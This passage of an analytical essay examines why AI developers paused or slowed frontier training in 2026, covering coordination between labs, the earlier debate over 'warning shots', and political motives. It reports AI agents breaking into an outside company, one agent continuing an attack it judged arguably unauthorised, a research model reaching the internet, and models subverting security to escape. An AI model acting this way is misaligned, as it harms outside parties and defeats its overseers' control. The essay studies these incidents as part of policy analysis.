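Developers may also have been willing to stop only if others did too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on Amodei's essay, repeats Anthropic's argument that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. On the day OpenAI announced its training pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the industry needed tools to coordinate pacing across labs and countries.

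If developers are only waiting for one another to stop, a reliable way to check that rivals have stopped should be enough. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each company for this reason, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Checking rivals won't help with ordinary competitive pressure, where a developer simply wants the revenue from its next model.

The reported pause in code-breaking research best supports the explanation that developers wait for their competitors to stop too, because the US government had asked all the main competitors to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, each halted or delayed training without any promise from the others, which is evidence against this explanation. But those halts lasted only weeks, and a company willing to pause alone for a few weeks might refuse to do so for a year.

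### No cascade to break

If every developer's own evidence was good, there was no deployment cascade for disclosures to disrupt.

Amodei makes this argument about the early years, though not in terms of cascades. He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying their alignment felt like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A developer that judged its models this way could ignore the Bing chatbot's threats based entirely on its own evidence.

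On this account, a developer should hold back as soon as its own results turn bad, even if rivals continue. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but not the GPT-4o update in April 2025. The GPT-4o update and Anthropic's unread test records are not evidence of a cascade, because neither company is known to have been following a rival.

The most convincing evidence of a cascade would be a developer that released a model despite bad results because it had concluded from a rival's release that the risk was acceptable. No such case is publicly known. The closest examples are safety frameworks that take rivals' releases into account, but their rationale is that another dangerous model adds little harm, not that the model is safe.

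Weak news, added safeguards and competitive pressure are therefore enough to explain the releases so far without a cascade, though nobody has measured how much each mattered. A cascade could still have made developers more confident than their tests justified.

### The debate about warning shots

For years before July 2026, people who worried about AI argued over whether a "warning shot", a frightening but limited accident, would make anyone more careful. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares doubted that governments would respond sensibly. At the time, he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

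His evidence was the response to COVID-19. Early in 2021 he had advised people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, to treat the pandemic as practice for AI. One possible goal was a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. By his account they achieved approximately nothing, even though the pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and only a few researchers had a stake in this work. The commercial interests behind AI are enormous, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract, so he expected governments to handle AI even worse.

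Several people who replied thought he was generalising from one failure. One listed dangers that governments had taken seriously, including the Y2K computer bug, asteroids and leftover Soviet weapons, and argued that a warning is more likely to work if the harm is sudden, decision-makers feel personally at risk and a response is already available. The pandemic had led another, based in Britain, to think that policy was easy to influence.

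One reply suggested that a warning shot might work without governments. The leading labs might decide to focus more on safety or agree to slow deployment, which might give researchers a couple of extra years. Another reply mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7 percent chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

Other writers asked what kind of accident would be convincing. A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* thought that catching a model clearly subverting security measures while trying to escape would be enough, because misalignment would be the only good explanation. Holly Elmore was more doubtful in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. She argued that several earlier warning shots failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening, and that her alarm at first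 seeing a computer talk depended mostly on how much she had already thought about AI.

Soares looks mostly right about Washington. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings meeting "political intransigence" there in mid-September. Lawmakers were pushing a bill for an AI kill switch by August 10, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), and were still promoting it a month later. The government had shown it could act quickly when it forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in June, but it did so because the model's safeguards could be bypassed, not because the model had acted on its own.

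The hope that labs would respond without new laws came partly true. No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to halt training, and both put a lot of work into monitoring and test security, but they slowed down far less than the reply had hoped. Lifland reports modelling suggesting that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since the rest of its research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate, but a two-year delay would still be more than 200 times as long.

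The prediction market's forecast looks too pessimistic, because many people at the leading labs signed the pacing letter soon after OpenAI's disclosure. However, their signatures may not meet the market's exact terms.

The July break-in also came close to the clear case some writers had hoped for. In records OpenAI published, one agent reasoned that it was attacking an outside company and that this was arguably unauthorised, but the attack continued. As Elmore would have expected, people still disagreed over whether to blame the model or the test. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and quarantined the research model behind most of the attack. Readers of *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* also praised the company for temporarily taking a misaligned internal model offline. OpenAI hadn't intended to release the quarantined model, so isolating it was a much smaller sacrifice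 than withdrawing a product would have been.

### Why developers slowed down in 2026

The pauses that did happen have three main possible explanations. Developers may have learned something about their own models, seen that their rivals would accept a slower pace, or wanted to act before voters and lawmakers did.

| Reading | What one would expect | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
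| They learned something about their own models | Pauses at different times, over faults that each developer can name | OpenAI halted training after a research model got onto the internet | Anthropic said no incident had caused its training delay |
| They saw that rivals would accept slowing | Pauses soon after the September endorsements, in several companies | OpenAI halted training eight days later | OpenAI's first halt came before the endorsements, and Google and Meta announced none |
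| They were acting ahead of elections and regulation | Public promises before the November 3 vote and little costly action after it | Four lab heads endorsed pacing about seven weeks before the vote | Anthropic announced its training delay and staff transfers four weeks after it |

OpenAI attributed its August safeguards to discoveries about its own models, but its accounts differ slightly. On August 18 it told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later, it wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the break-in "and, separately," to Astra's capabilities. The statements are compatible if "specifically" meant that the break-in was not the only cause. But the break-in must have caused at least part of the response, because OpenAI stopped some research immediately afterward, more than two weeks before it reached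 its conclusion about Astra.

OpenAI may have had legal reasons to play down the connection. On August 3, fifteen Republican state attorneys general had called the incident "unprecedented and alarming" and demanded that the company preserve its data. A company under such scrutiny might prefer to describe new safeguards as preparation for more capable models rather than as repairs.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, which he thought could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable.

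This is the clearest statement by any lab head that a rival's disclosure helped change his mind, though Amodei also cited Anthropic's own break-ins as evidence. His later statement that no incident had caused the delay in pretraining doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one. The disclosed break-in could have convinced him that the whole industry should slow down, and that could have led to the delay without any new accident.

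He also said he would use the extra time to study how models deceive and attack, which researchers can now do directly because today's models are capable of both. He thinks another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That helps explain, without assuming a political motive, why someone who opposed a pause in 2023 would favour pacing now.

There is less evidence that developers slowed down because they saw that others would. Amodei separated what Anthropic would do alone, admitting outside evaluators, from limits on the speed of progress, which he thought would require the whole industry and some government help. By his account, the part that depended on rivals had not begun when those rivals endorsed the plan. Their support may have made later pauses easier to announce, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made its pause conditional on anyone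 else's.

Political motives are harder to dismiss. Berkowitz points out that data centres were unpopular and that lawmakers had suddenly seen an advantage in cracking down on AI before the midterm elections. He thinks publicly putting safety first might have been the industry's only way to avoid rules it had no part in writing. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported in early October that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

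*Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that experts feared the chance to regulate AI would pass as the elections approached. An executive who sincerely wanted regulation therefore had the same reason to speak in September as one who wanted to prevent it.

Warnings had drawbacks for the companies too. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, Axios reported, though another investor found the company's warnings credible. And companies trying to avoid regulation would have had little reason to ask for it when neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to pass any, unless they hoped to shape the rules. Amodei did propose principles for legislation in his second essay, after the Democrats had won the midterms. That timing counts against David Sacks's suggestion of an election stunt, but a company that expected new laws would probably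 have done the same.

Outside experts mostly cared more about who should make these decisions than about the companies' motives. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Barez told the Science Media Centre that this was great news but such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called it one small step and complained that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

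Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. He told Axios in August that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough to keep people in charge, and that governments should stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes the September endorsements as a rare agreement among the labs, one that other forces were still working against.

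The three motives are compatible. What OpenAI discovered about its own models best explains what it stopped and when, while politics may better explain why the companies talked so publicly about slowing down. A company that cared only about appearances would have little reason to pause work when outsiders would never hear about it, so a record of how often OpenAI's staff halt runs after safety alerts would be better evidence of its motives than anything its executives have said.
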